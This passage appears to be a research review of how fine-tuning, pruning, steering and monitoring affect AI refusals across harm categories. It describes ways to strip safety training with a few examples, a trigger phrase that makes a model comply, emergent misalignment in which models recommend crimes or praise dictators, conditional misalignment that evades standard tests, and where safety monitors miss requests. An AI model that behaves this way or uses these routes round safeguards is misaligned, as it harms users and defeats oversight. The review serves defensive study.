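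Overlap in weights still does not establish how far an intervention will spread. *Faithfulness to Refusal* predicts that editing the combined hate and crime rows once would make a model refuse both, and that similarity between the categories should make this possible. As with the two methods of pruning refusal in Llama, two ways of ranking the rows for the same category selected sets that overlapped by only 3% to 6%, and editing either set produced high refusal rates. Categories with little overlap may therefore still affect each other.

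Spillover may also follow similarity in the type of task more than similarity in subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The behaviour spread fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across types of task, and was usually strongest when the training and test tasks matched. Prompts that gave a model more opportunity to behave badly also produced more bad behaviour. A matrix organised only by harm category could therefore look even when spillover depends strongly on what the prompts ask the model to do.

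## Does training on one kind of harm change the others?

Developers often fine-tune models but rarely prune or steer them before release, and some let customers fine-tune them too. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a chatbot on a few malware requests paired with compliant answers, and it then starts writing hate speech as well. This might happen because the model relies on a shared concept of harm, or because fine-tuning itself can weaken refusals, even when the training data are harmless.

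### A few harmful examples, and some harmless ones

Qi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then tested each model on HEx-PHI, which did not overlap with the training data, and GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses that received the worst rating before and after training. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

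| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca (everyday tasks) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (everyday tasks) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, undid most of its safety training, and made its answers more harmful in all 11 categories. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence for a single concept of harm.

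The obedience examples undermine that reading. In them, the model takes the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and either restates that identity or carries out a harmless task, such as writing something funny about cats. None of the ten examples contains toxic or sensitive vocabulary, yet they did about as much damage to GPT-3.5 as ten harmful examples. The test prompts also told the model to be obedient, but the original model refused under the same instructions. In both sets of ten, the model always does what the user wants. A model that learned to comply with everything would comply with requests in every harm category, even without any concept of harm.

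Training on ordinary datasets did less damage, even though one pass through Alpaca involves tens of thousands of tasks. Harmful examples each do far more damage. But the results with Alpaca and Dolly show that some spread occurs without harmful content or deliberate training in obedience.

The damage from harmless training was also uneven. In both models, malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the safety data or the pretraining text may have covered some categories better than others. This unevenness could distort a transfer matrix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on malware answers makes a model comply with 40% more fraud requests and 25% more hate speech requests. The damage would seem to spread more to fraud because fraud is more similar to malware. But if training on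 harmless tasks adds 20% for fraud and 5% for hate speech, the malware data itself adds only 20% for each. The near-even spread that Kabir and Tiganj found after training on single categories needs the same correction before it can count as evidence that harmlessness is one concept.

Another of the 2023 experiments shows that a meaningless cue can control the spread. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful requests that included three "magic words" and had compliant answers, mixed with 100 harmful requests that lacked the words and had refusals. The trained model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of plain HEx-PHI requests and 63.3% of those ending in the three words. It had learned to comply when the words were present, even on requests that weren't in its training data. Training can therefore easily make spread depend on such a cue, though this doesn't mean that it normally does.

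Orgad and colleagues repeated the harmless control on newer models, training each for one pass through the Dolly dataset. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on HEx-PHI without any jailbreak. The scores from before this training come from the untranslated requests in their multilingual experiment.

| Model | Before Dolly | After Dolly | Pruned, before Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
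| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

Training on harmless data made Llama's responses more than ten times as harmful. Pruning the weights for harmful answers beforehand prevented most of the increase in Llama, less of it in Qwen-14B, and none in Qwen-32B, whose harmfulness score rose by 0.140 with pruning and 0.129 without. The pruned Qwen-32B ended up safer than the unpruned one only because its score started lower. In Llama, at least, training on harmless data seems mainly to weaken refusal, which exposes the model's ability to write harmful answers, and pruning seems to help by damaging that ability first.

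### Training refusal and holding out a category

Researchers could also test whether learning to refuse some kinds of harmful request leads a model to refuse others. They would take a model without safety training, teach it to refuse ten categories of harmful request, and test it on an eleventh left out of training. A search found no study of this design.

The closest evidence has gaps. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with 100 harmful examples in the training data, GPT-3.5's rate of fully harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, but they did not separate the refusals by category. The effects of the single-category edits in *C-ΔΘ* spread to the other categories, but every edit trained the model to give the same stock refusals.

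A held-out experiment would also need a control like Alpaca or Dolly. Researchers could train a second model to decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a missing attachment, using the same number of examples and the same wording as for the first model. If the second model also began to refuse requests for hate speech, the first model's refusals in an unseen category might only reflect a general tendency to decline.

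### Emergent misalignment

Harmful fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Models trained this way begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the test. It was 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a general benchmark and 23.1 on a test of deception.

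Turner and colleagues later built three datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, which produce stronger effects in smaller models. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice responded to a bored user by suggesting street racing on deserted roads at night.

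These experiments differ from a transfer matrix in what they measure. Emergent misalignment is harm that nobody asked for, whereas a matrix usually records compliance with harmful requests. A model could become more willing to write malware on demand without ever recommending crimes to a bored user. (Mushtaq and colleagues use the same term for the spread of refusal unlearning, which is closer to the matrix.)

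The best evidence that emergent misalignment involves something more abstract than the training text comes from a control in the original study. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) confirms that models trained on this educational version still write insecure code at similar rates, so they learned the narrow behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. If the code's format or vocabulary had caused the spread, the purpose of the request should not have mattered.

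Two later results weaken the control. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the expected difference did not appear. However, this model responds only weakly to insecure code, so it is a poor test of the difference. *Inoculation Prompting* reports a more serious problem. Models trained on educational code sometimes gave misaligned answers when a system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. The educational framing had apparently limited some of the misalignment to a particular context rather than preventing it.

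Mixing harmless data into the training set can have a similar effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data were ordinary conversations, and only one of six models trained on the medical, financial and sports datasets became significantly misaligned. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 could look aligned on standard questions but give misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. This happened more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. Testing such a model only with ordinary prompts would miss the spread of misalignment.

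### The persona account

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI explain emergent misalignment through the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Its training text includes villains, cynics and people who give terrible advice. Imitating one of these characters makes bad medical advice more probable, so fine-tuning on such advice reinforces the imitation. The character also lies, mocks and recommends crimes, so the model begins to do these things too.

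They first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

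The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the characters. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased after training on wrong answers, then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training data were bad, before any misalignment appeared in the test answers.

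However, the toxic persona does not explain everything. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm and satire. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce errors. The datasets also led to different patterns of bad behaviour, and the pattern from insecure code was the most distinctive. The evidence therefore looks more like several related personas than a single concept of harm.

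Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The misalignment must therefore depend mostly on something the model learned before refusal training.

The effects of training on good examples also spread across domains. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Similarly brief fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code. Even after longer training, however, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

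### The shared-direction account

Soligo and colleagues describe the common factor as a direction in a model's activations and make no claim about characters. They find it by averaging a misaligned model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this direction to an aligned model makes it misaligned, and removing it from many models trained in different ways makes them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If training on bad medical advice and training on reckless sports tips shift a model's activations in the same direction, one internal change might explain all the spread.

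Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on a wider range of training data. They rewrote datasets in another format but kept the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a function that returns the wrong answer about blood donation. They also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The table gives the average cosines between the resulting misalignment directions.

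| Base model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

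The directions are similar when the training data share a conversational format, but mostly not otherwise. Writing the same medical advice as code reduces the cosine similarity to 0.46. Changing the format also affected behaviour, reducing emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

Training a model on answers that express an odd but harmless taste in music, such as a liking for recorder solos, also causes emergent misalignment. The resulting direction is nearly parallel to the one from dangerous medical advice. This is hard to explain if the model is learning a concept of harm. The directions may well represent something harmful, since they come from misaligned answers, but a model can move along them without harmful training data. Perhaps it learns to be the sort of speaker who gives answers that most people would dislike.

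Li and colleagues also tried to remove misalignment from an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from an insecure-code model increased them to 15.28%. The increase is odd because two directions with a cosine near zero should barely interfere with each other. It shows that ablating the insecure-code direction is not a general remedy. Ablating a random direction would help show whether the insecure-code direction is special or the model is just easy to disturb.

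### Predicting the spread from similarity

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, rather than through a shared direction. Using the original model, before any harmful training, they recorded the activation of each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured its cosine distance from the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and used GPT-5.4 to score how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get answers with higher evil scores. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before the narrow training could predict how misaligned the answers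 would be afterwards.

The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise in individual answers, and it comes from the best layer in each model. Open-ended prompts are also a confound for the three advice datasets, because they were closer to those datasets and give a model more room to misbehave. This confound did not appear for insecure code, where the pattern was still strong.

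This kind of similarity fits the surface-cue view, but it also fits others, because activations reflect topic and purpose as well as format. Still, some of the spread is clearly sensitive to superficial changes. Li and colleagues appended a few random tokens to each of eight standard questions and found that the evil scores for a single question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The tokens left the question's meaning almost unchanged, and distance from the training data did not reliably predict their effect either.

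The same researchers argue that their results rule out a general evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, distance from the training data no longer predicted the answers, with an average correlation of −0.08 across four models. But the models differed widely. The correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in OLMo, where the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning had. Instructing a model to be evil may also be a poor stand-in for fine-tuning, since Wang and colleagues describe several personas that different datasets amplify to different degrees.

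Nadaf provides more direct support for the persona account, though from a single model. He had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. For each of four domains, the differences in activation formed a subspace of four directions. These subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would, and the part they shared lay mostly outside a similar subspace for writing style. Blocking the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random one made no difference. But blocking the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there was nothing to spread to other domains.

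### Bad character and harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues avoid that problem with pruning experiments that connect emergent misalignment to the harmful-answer weights. They fine-tuned one model for each of Turner and colleagues' three domains on 5,000 examples of bad advice, then had it answer 1,000 further questions. They used these answers to find the weights that most supported bad advice and pruned those weights from the original model, which had received no harmful training. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice and asked it eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and unrelated to the training domain, so bad financial tips from a model trained on bad financial advice did not count.

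Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and all three domains. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice as readily as the unpruned ones, even on the questions used to choose the weights, so pruning limited only how far the behaviour spread. Pruning random weights of matching size did not limit the spread.

In most cases the benefit carried over between domains. For example, weights chosen using bad medical advice could reduce the misalignment that later came from risky financial advice. The weight sets for the three domains also overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia. This is good evidence for a shared component, but all three datasets consist of requests for advice answered with bad advice, and they are also the datasets whose directions agree most closely. Orgad and colleagues left out insecure code because most of their models weren't built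 for coding, so the experiment can't show whether the shared weights contribute to bad character in general or only to bad advice.

They also pruned the harmful-answer weights, which several harm categories share, and then fine-tuned the models on bad advice. Emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less than when they pruned the bad-advice weights. If harmful answers and emergent misalignment both depended on one general concept of harm, damaging it should have reduced both.

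A model may therefore have at least two broadly shared components, one that helps it write harmful answers on request and another that gives it a generally bad character after training on a narrow set of bad advice. The persona experiments fit this division, because the generally bad character developed just as readily in a model without refusal training.

The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers chose the pruning strength for bad advice by how well it reduced emergent misalignment but tuned the harmful-answer pruning for a different purpose. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples might also repair one kind of damage more easily than the other. A fairer test would match the strength of the two prunings. It would also run the comparison in reverse, by pruning the bad-advice weights and then measuring how well the model writes malware and hate speech when it cannot refuse.

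## What each view implies for oversight of a single category

Targeted oversight applies permissions, safeguards, monitors or audits to only one harm category. A security firm, for example, may want a chatbot that helps its staff analyse malware but still refuses to write hate speech. The table gives each view's predictions for four oversight tasks that target malware.

| Task | One concept | Surface cues | Shared core with specific parts |
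|---|---|---|---|
| Permit malware requests for a qualified user | Refusals weaken in every category | Refusals weaken wherever requests or refusals are worded alike | Refusals weaken partly in other categories, less so if the change acts only on the malware part |
| Strengthen protection against malware | Every category improves about equally | Similarly worded requests meet more refusals, including harmless ones | Other categories improve somewhat but also need their own training data |
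| Monitor for harm | One general detector also catches unfamiliar categories | Any detector misses new wording and flags harmless lookalikes | A general detector works best alongside specific ones |
| Audit after a narrow change | A test of any one category reveals the damage | The audit must vary wording as well as category | The audit must cover every category |

### Permitting one category

Medical advice may be harmful from a general chatbot but essential from a medical one. Mushtaq and colleagues give this as a reason to unlearn refusals in a single domain. Their cybersecurity intervention came fairly close to doing so, since refusals in most other domains barely changed. Unlearning safety refusals weakened refusals in nearly every domain, and the researchers tried to repair this damage with a retain set.

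The repair adds a second term to the training loss. The first term still makes safety refusals less likely, while the second makes refusals from the other domains more likely, with an equal number of examples from each. The retain set also includes harmless Alpaca tasks so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The researchers tried one, two and three retain examples for every unlearning example and reported the best results. The table gives the percentage of requests refused or, for bias, the percentage of unbiased answers.

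| Domain | Mistral: original | Safety unlearned | With retain set | Qwen: original | Safety unlearned | With retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 69.5 | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94 | 100 | 71 | 83 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
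| Privacy | 28 | 9.5 | 18 | 32 | 25 | 25 |

Qwen regained 42 of the 80 points it had lost on cybersecurity, but only 8 of 38 on bias and none of 7 on privacy. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, while its bias score regained 17 of the 57 points it had lost.

Retain sets worked better when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers instead of unlearning refusals. Mistral's bias score returned to 96%, but its cybersecurity refusals rose to 99%, well above the original 67%, so the repair can also overshoot. A security firm using this version would get less help with its work than it would from the original model.

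One would expect incomplete recovery if the domains share a mechanism that the permission has to weaken. Recovery could also be incomplete because the retain set was too small or the two terms of the loss were poorly balanced. The retain set covered every measured domain, so the results don't show whether it would protect a domain that a developer forgot to include. Leaving one domain out of the retain set and then testing it would answer this question.

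### Deciding when to act

Permission granted by changing a model's weights applies to everyone who uses that version. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) presents conditional steering, which instead leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes only on selected prompts. It uses a behaviour vector *v*, which makes a model more likely to refuse, and a condition vector *c*, which represents a class of prompts, such as hate speech.

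As the model processes a prompt, the method compares its activation *h* with the condition vector. The similarity score *s* is roughly the size of the cosine between them, ignoring its sign. The simplest rule is

new activation = *h* + *αv* if *s* > *θ*, and *h* otherwise

Here *θ* is a threshold and *α* sets the strength. If a prompt meets the condition, the method adds the refusal vector at every later step, so the whole response is affected. In layers where the target prompts score lower than other prompts, the rule uses *s* < *θ* instead. An automatic search chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison that best separate the training prompts.

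Lee and colleagues first tested a single condition for harmful prompts in general. With this condition, Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3, refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, but only 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Adding the refusal vector without a condition made models refuse harmless prompts as well.

They then built separate conditions for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. They rewrote each of 1,300 everyday Alpaca tasks five times, once per category, and computed each condition vector by comparing one category with the other four and the original tasks. This cancels much of what the categories share and leaves mostly what is distinctive about each. Developers can then combine the conditions into rules, such as refusing anything that is either hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. They can also permit a category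 by subtracting the refusal vector when its condition is met.

Conditional steering uses category-specific information to determine when to intervene, then applies the same refusal vector every time. It therefore requires a model to tell categories apart, but not to refuse them through separate mechanisms. Its success is compatible with all three views, because even a model with one concept of harm must represent the topics of its prompts.

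The method works less well when categories are hard to distinguish. Lee and colleagues also reversed the rule so that a model answered only one category and refused everything else. This was more effective when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions. The restriction generally worked better the further a category's prompts were in meaning from the others. The restricted models also refused malware and gambling requests, which had not been used to build the conditions. The rule refuses anything outside the permitted category, so these refusals are not evidence of a general concept of harm.

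Rules can also conflict. For example, a request for malware that steals medical records could meet one condition that permits an answer and another that forbids it. Lee and colleagues found that removing some refusals while adding others could make the new refusals less effective. In the CAM-Steer experiments by Wang and colleagues, conditional steering lowered Llama's average defence success rate from 72.43% to 69.14%.

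Recognising a topic is also different from recognising harm within it. Harmless questions about hate crime law share vocabulary with hate speech, so a condition computed against ordinary tasks and other categories may not exclude them. Conversely, a permission for health advice may also cover a request to poison someone that reads like a question about drug doses. A hospital would still need a separate safeguard for harmful requests within the permitted category.

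### Strengthening one category

If harm categories share a mechanism, developers should be able to protect against many of them with training data from only a few. *C-ΔΘ* offers some support for this, since editing a model to refuse one category increased its refusals in all five measured categories.

Ordinary safety training seems to extend less evenly across harm categories. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorts training and test prompts into the eleven HEx-PHI categories, plus a group for prompts that are not clearly harmful. After standard DPO, models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts from categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% for the others. The rate was 32.6% for economic harm, which made up 3.4% of the training data, and 8.3% for physical harm, which made up 12.2%.

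These figures suggest that protection doesn't extend fully to categories with little data. However, the categories also differ in other ways. Models have long been more willing to help with requests about economic harm, perhaps because these look more like ordinary business questions. Illegal activity made up the largest share of the training data, 26.1%, but still had a harmful response rate of 21.6%.

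In the same experiments, a staged training method reduced harmful responses to 7.5% in the rare categories and 4.4% in the common ones, which is 75% and 73% lower than with standard DPO. Both groups therefore improved by almost the same proportion, though a gap between them remained. Because the rare categories had some training data, this is weaker evidence of transfer than an experiment that left them out entirely would provide.

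Stronger protection can also affect harmless requests. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful answers, Llama began to refuse most harmless questions about personal finance, while the Qwen models often apologised but still answered. The share of questions that received a long answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1% in Llama, but only from about 99% to 93.3% in Qwen-14B and 89.7% in Qwen-32B. The pruned Llama would have lost most of its usefulness as a financial assistant, while the pruned Qwen models would mainly have had a worse tone.

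This result shows that two models can respond very differently to the same kind of protection. Because the pruning used a mixture of harms, the result doesn't show that protecting against malware alone would make a model refuse financial questions. Orgad and colleagues present pruning as a way to study models rather than a defence ready for use, partly because of these side effects.

### One general detector or several

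A monitor can be a separate classifier that reads prompts, or a probe, so it does not have to change the model. If harm categories have something recognisable in common, a monitor trained on some of them should also catch others.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests this directly by removing all training examples about four risk topics, chosen at random from WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts. A classifier trained on the remaining topics still caught most harmful prompts about the missing ones. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. Copyright may be unusual because a request to reproduce a protected song looks much like a request to reproduce one whose copyright has expired.

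This is good evidence for a general detector, but the topics left out of training came from the same collection as the training data, so the classifier could have relied partly on the collection's style. Wang and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security* that probes often miss harmful prompts from an unfamiliar collection. A stricter test would leave a category out of training and take its test prompts from another collection.

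Monitors for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, show a similar pattern. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors by their early intervention rate, which is how often they catch an agent's bad behaviour early. Removing one category's examples from the instructions of a language-model judge lowered this rate by only 0.02 on average, though the judge had probably learned about all the categories in pretraining. The rate for a monitor that looks for fixed text patterns fell by 0.07 on average and by 0.14 for attacks on the software supply chain.

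Detectors do miss whole categories in practice. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail deployed by the technology company Sangfor that let through requests for help with gambling operations. The requests were worded unremarkably, and the guardrail had never learned that the topic was forbidden. This is partly a matter of policy, since gambling is legal in many places and a detector could not work out what a particular company prohibits from a general concept of harm.

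Sangfor's remedy is to look for unfamiliar topics instead of trying to recognise every harm in advance. The system measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, and keeps it for review if that distance is greater than for 99% of the training examples. Reviewers then decide whether a group of such conversations represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. If it is a new harm, the detector can learn the category from those conversations.

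Recognising that something is harmful is easier than recognising that it belongs to a new category. *ProGuard* (2025) tests whether models can recognise new categories by removing half the categories from the lists they use to classify unsafe content. Most models struggled to tell whether an unsafe item belonged to any listed category. A general detector may therefore stop an unfamiliar kind of request without helping its operators understand what is new about it.

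A detector built for one harm category may not be specific to it. Shah and colleagues' 55 probes learned to distinguish each kind of harm from everyday tasks, but not from other harms. A weapons probe could therefore work by responding to anything that sounds criminal, and if the other probes did the same, having 55 would add little. To build a specific detector, researchers need to include other harm categories among the negative examples, as Howard and colleagues did.

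Both kinds of detector have trouble with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) had evidently learned more than vocabulary, since they distinguished harmful from harmless XSTest prompts with AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier based on words alone. But at their default threshold, they would still have blocked about a third of the alarming but harmless requests in another dataset.

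*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes on 70 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes blocked 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless prompts, though they often still scored the harmful prompt in a pair higher than the harmless one.

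For example, suppose a probe scores a harmful weapons request 0.9 and its harmless partner 0.7, and scores a harmful financial request 0.5 and its harmless partner 0.3. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful financial request also blocks the harmless weapons request. With thresholds of 0.8 for weapons and 0.4 for finance, the probe classifies all four requests correctly.

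A practical system could therefore use one general measure of harm with a different threshold for each category. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models cover some risk categories much better than others, so operators can't assume that a threshold chosen for one will suit another. This design would fit the CAM-Steer results, in which separate risk scores provided much of the benefit. The system would also need a method, such as Sangfor's search for unusual conversations, to handle requests that fit no known category.

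### Cheaper protection and broader failures

Sharing between categories benefits developers. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 harmful requests to protect models against many unseen ones, and Orgad and colleagues reduced harmful answers across several categories by pruning on one. Developers who had to build a separate safeguard for every kind of harm would need far more data and would probably miss some kinds.

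The corresponding risk is that one failure affects every category. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, its answers became more harmful in all eleven categories. Someone who fine-tuned a model to get help with fraud could therefore also have made it write malware.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has safeguards in ten categories and an attack has a 5% chance of defeating each one. The expected number of failures is 0.5 whether the safeguards are independent or share a single mechanism. If they are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share a single mechanism, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail, and otherwise none do.

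Sharing by itself therefore doesn't change the average damage in this example. If a defender concentrates effort on the shared mechanism and reduces its chance of failure to 1%, the expected number of failures falls to 0.1. But attackers can concentrate their effort too, and a method that works against one category will probably work against the others. Separate safeguards make the most sense for a category where a single failure could be catastrophic, because the developer can't rely on good average performance there.

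Adding a monitor outside the model would help most if it failed on different requests than the model does. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guards and probes share many blind spots because both depend on how plainly a request is worded. Combining monitors helped little, but training on more varied wording helped.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that this trade-off becomes sharper as models grow, because larger models are easier to make safe with small, precise changes, but a change aimed at one harm is also more likely to affect the others. Their size comparison doesn't support the second point, since they measured how separable harmful abilities are from useful ones, not how much harm categories share. Separability also seems to stop increasing at the largest sizes tested. With refusal removed and no more than 0.05 lost in trivia accuracy,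 pruning reduced harmful answers by 95.2% in the 14-billion-parameter model and 90.8% in the 32-billion one.

Researchers would need a transfer matrix for each model to test whether sharing increases with size. Small models would be difficult to include, because pruning them damages harmful and useful abilities together. If pruning on malware makes a small model worse at everything, it will also get worse at producing hate speech, and the matrix will appear to show strong sharing. Until someone separates general damage from sharing, the claim that sharing increases with size gives little guidance about models much larger than 32 billion parameters.

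### Auditing after a narrow change

The same audit works whichever view is correct. After any change aimed at one category, an auditor should test the model on every category and on harmless requests that resemble each category's harmful ones in topic and wording. If the model has one concept of harm, the audit will reveal damage in any category. If the model relies on surface cues, the harmless requests will reveal a problem that harmful prompts alone would miss. If it has a shared core and specific parts, the audit will show which categories the change reached.

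Mushtaq and colleagues also recommend testing a broad range of safety domains after unlearning refusals. The results for each domain should be kept separate, because an average can hide a serious failure in one of them. When Mistral unlearned cybersecurity refusals, its scores in the other six domains fell by an average of about 6 percentage points, but its score in the safety domain fell by 30 points while most of the others changed little or not at all.

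A model's safety scores often differ widely between categories even without a narrow change. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models across 215 categories and finds no evidence of a "universally safe" model. In its privacy tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 23.9 points. An auditor therefore needs scores from before and after the change, or an old weakness could look like a new side effect.

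The financial advice experiment shows why audits should include harmless requests similar to the harmful ones. The pruned Llama gave fewer harmful answers, so an audit of harmful requests alone would have recorded it as a success. But it had also stopped giving most financial advice, which was visible only in its responses to harmless questions. The matched pairs that Park and colleagues wrote for each CatQA category are a useful model for such tests, because each harmless prompt closely resembles its harmful partner. Auditors should also vary the format and the system prompt, since some models misbehave only in settings that resemble their training data.

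A thorough audit with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts for each of eleven categories would need 4,400 prompts, which is manageable. If the auditor used different prompts before and after the change, a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% in one category would be only about 1.9 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Using the same prompts both times would usually reduce this noise. The audit also makes 22 comparisons, and at the 5% significance level about one of them would appear significant even if nothing had changed. Auditors should therefore use new prompts to retest any category that appears to have changed.
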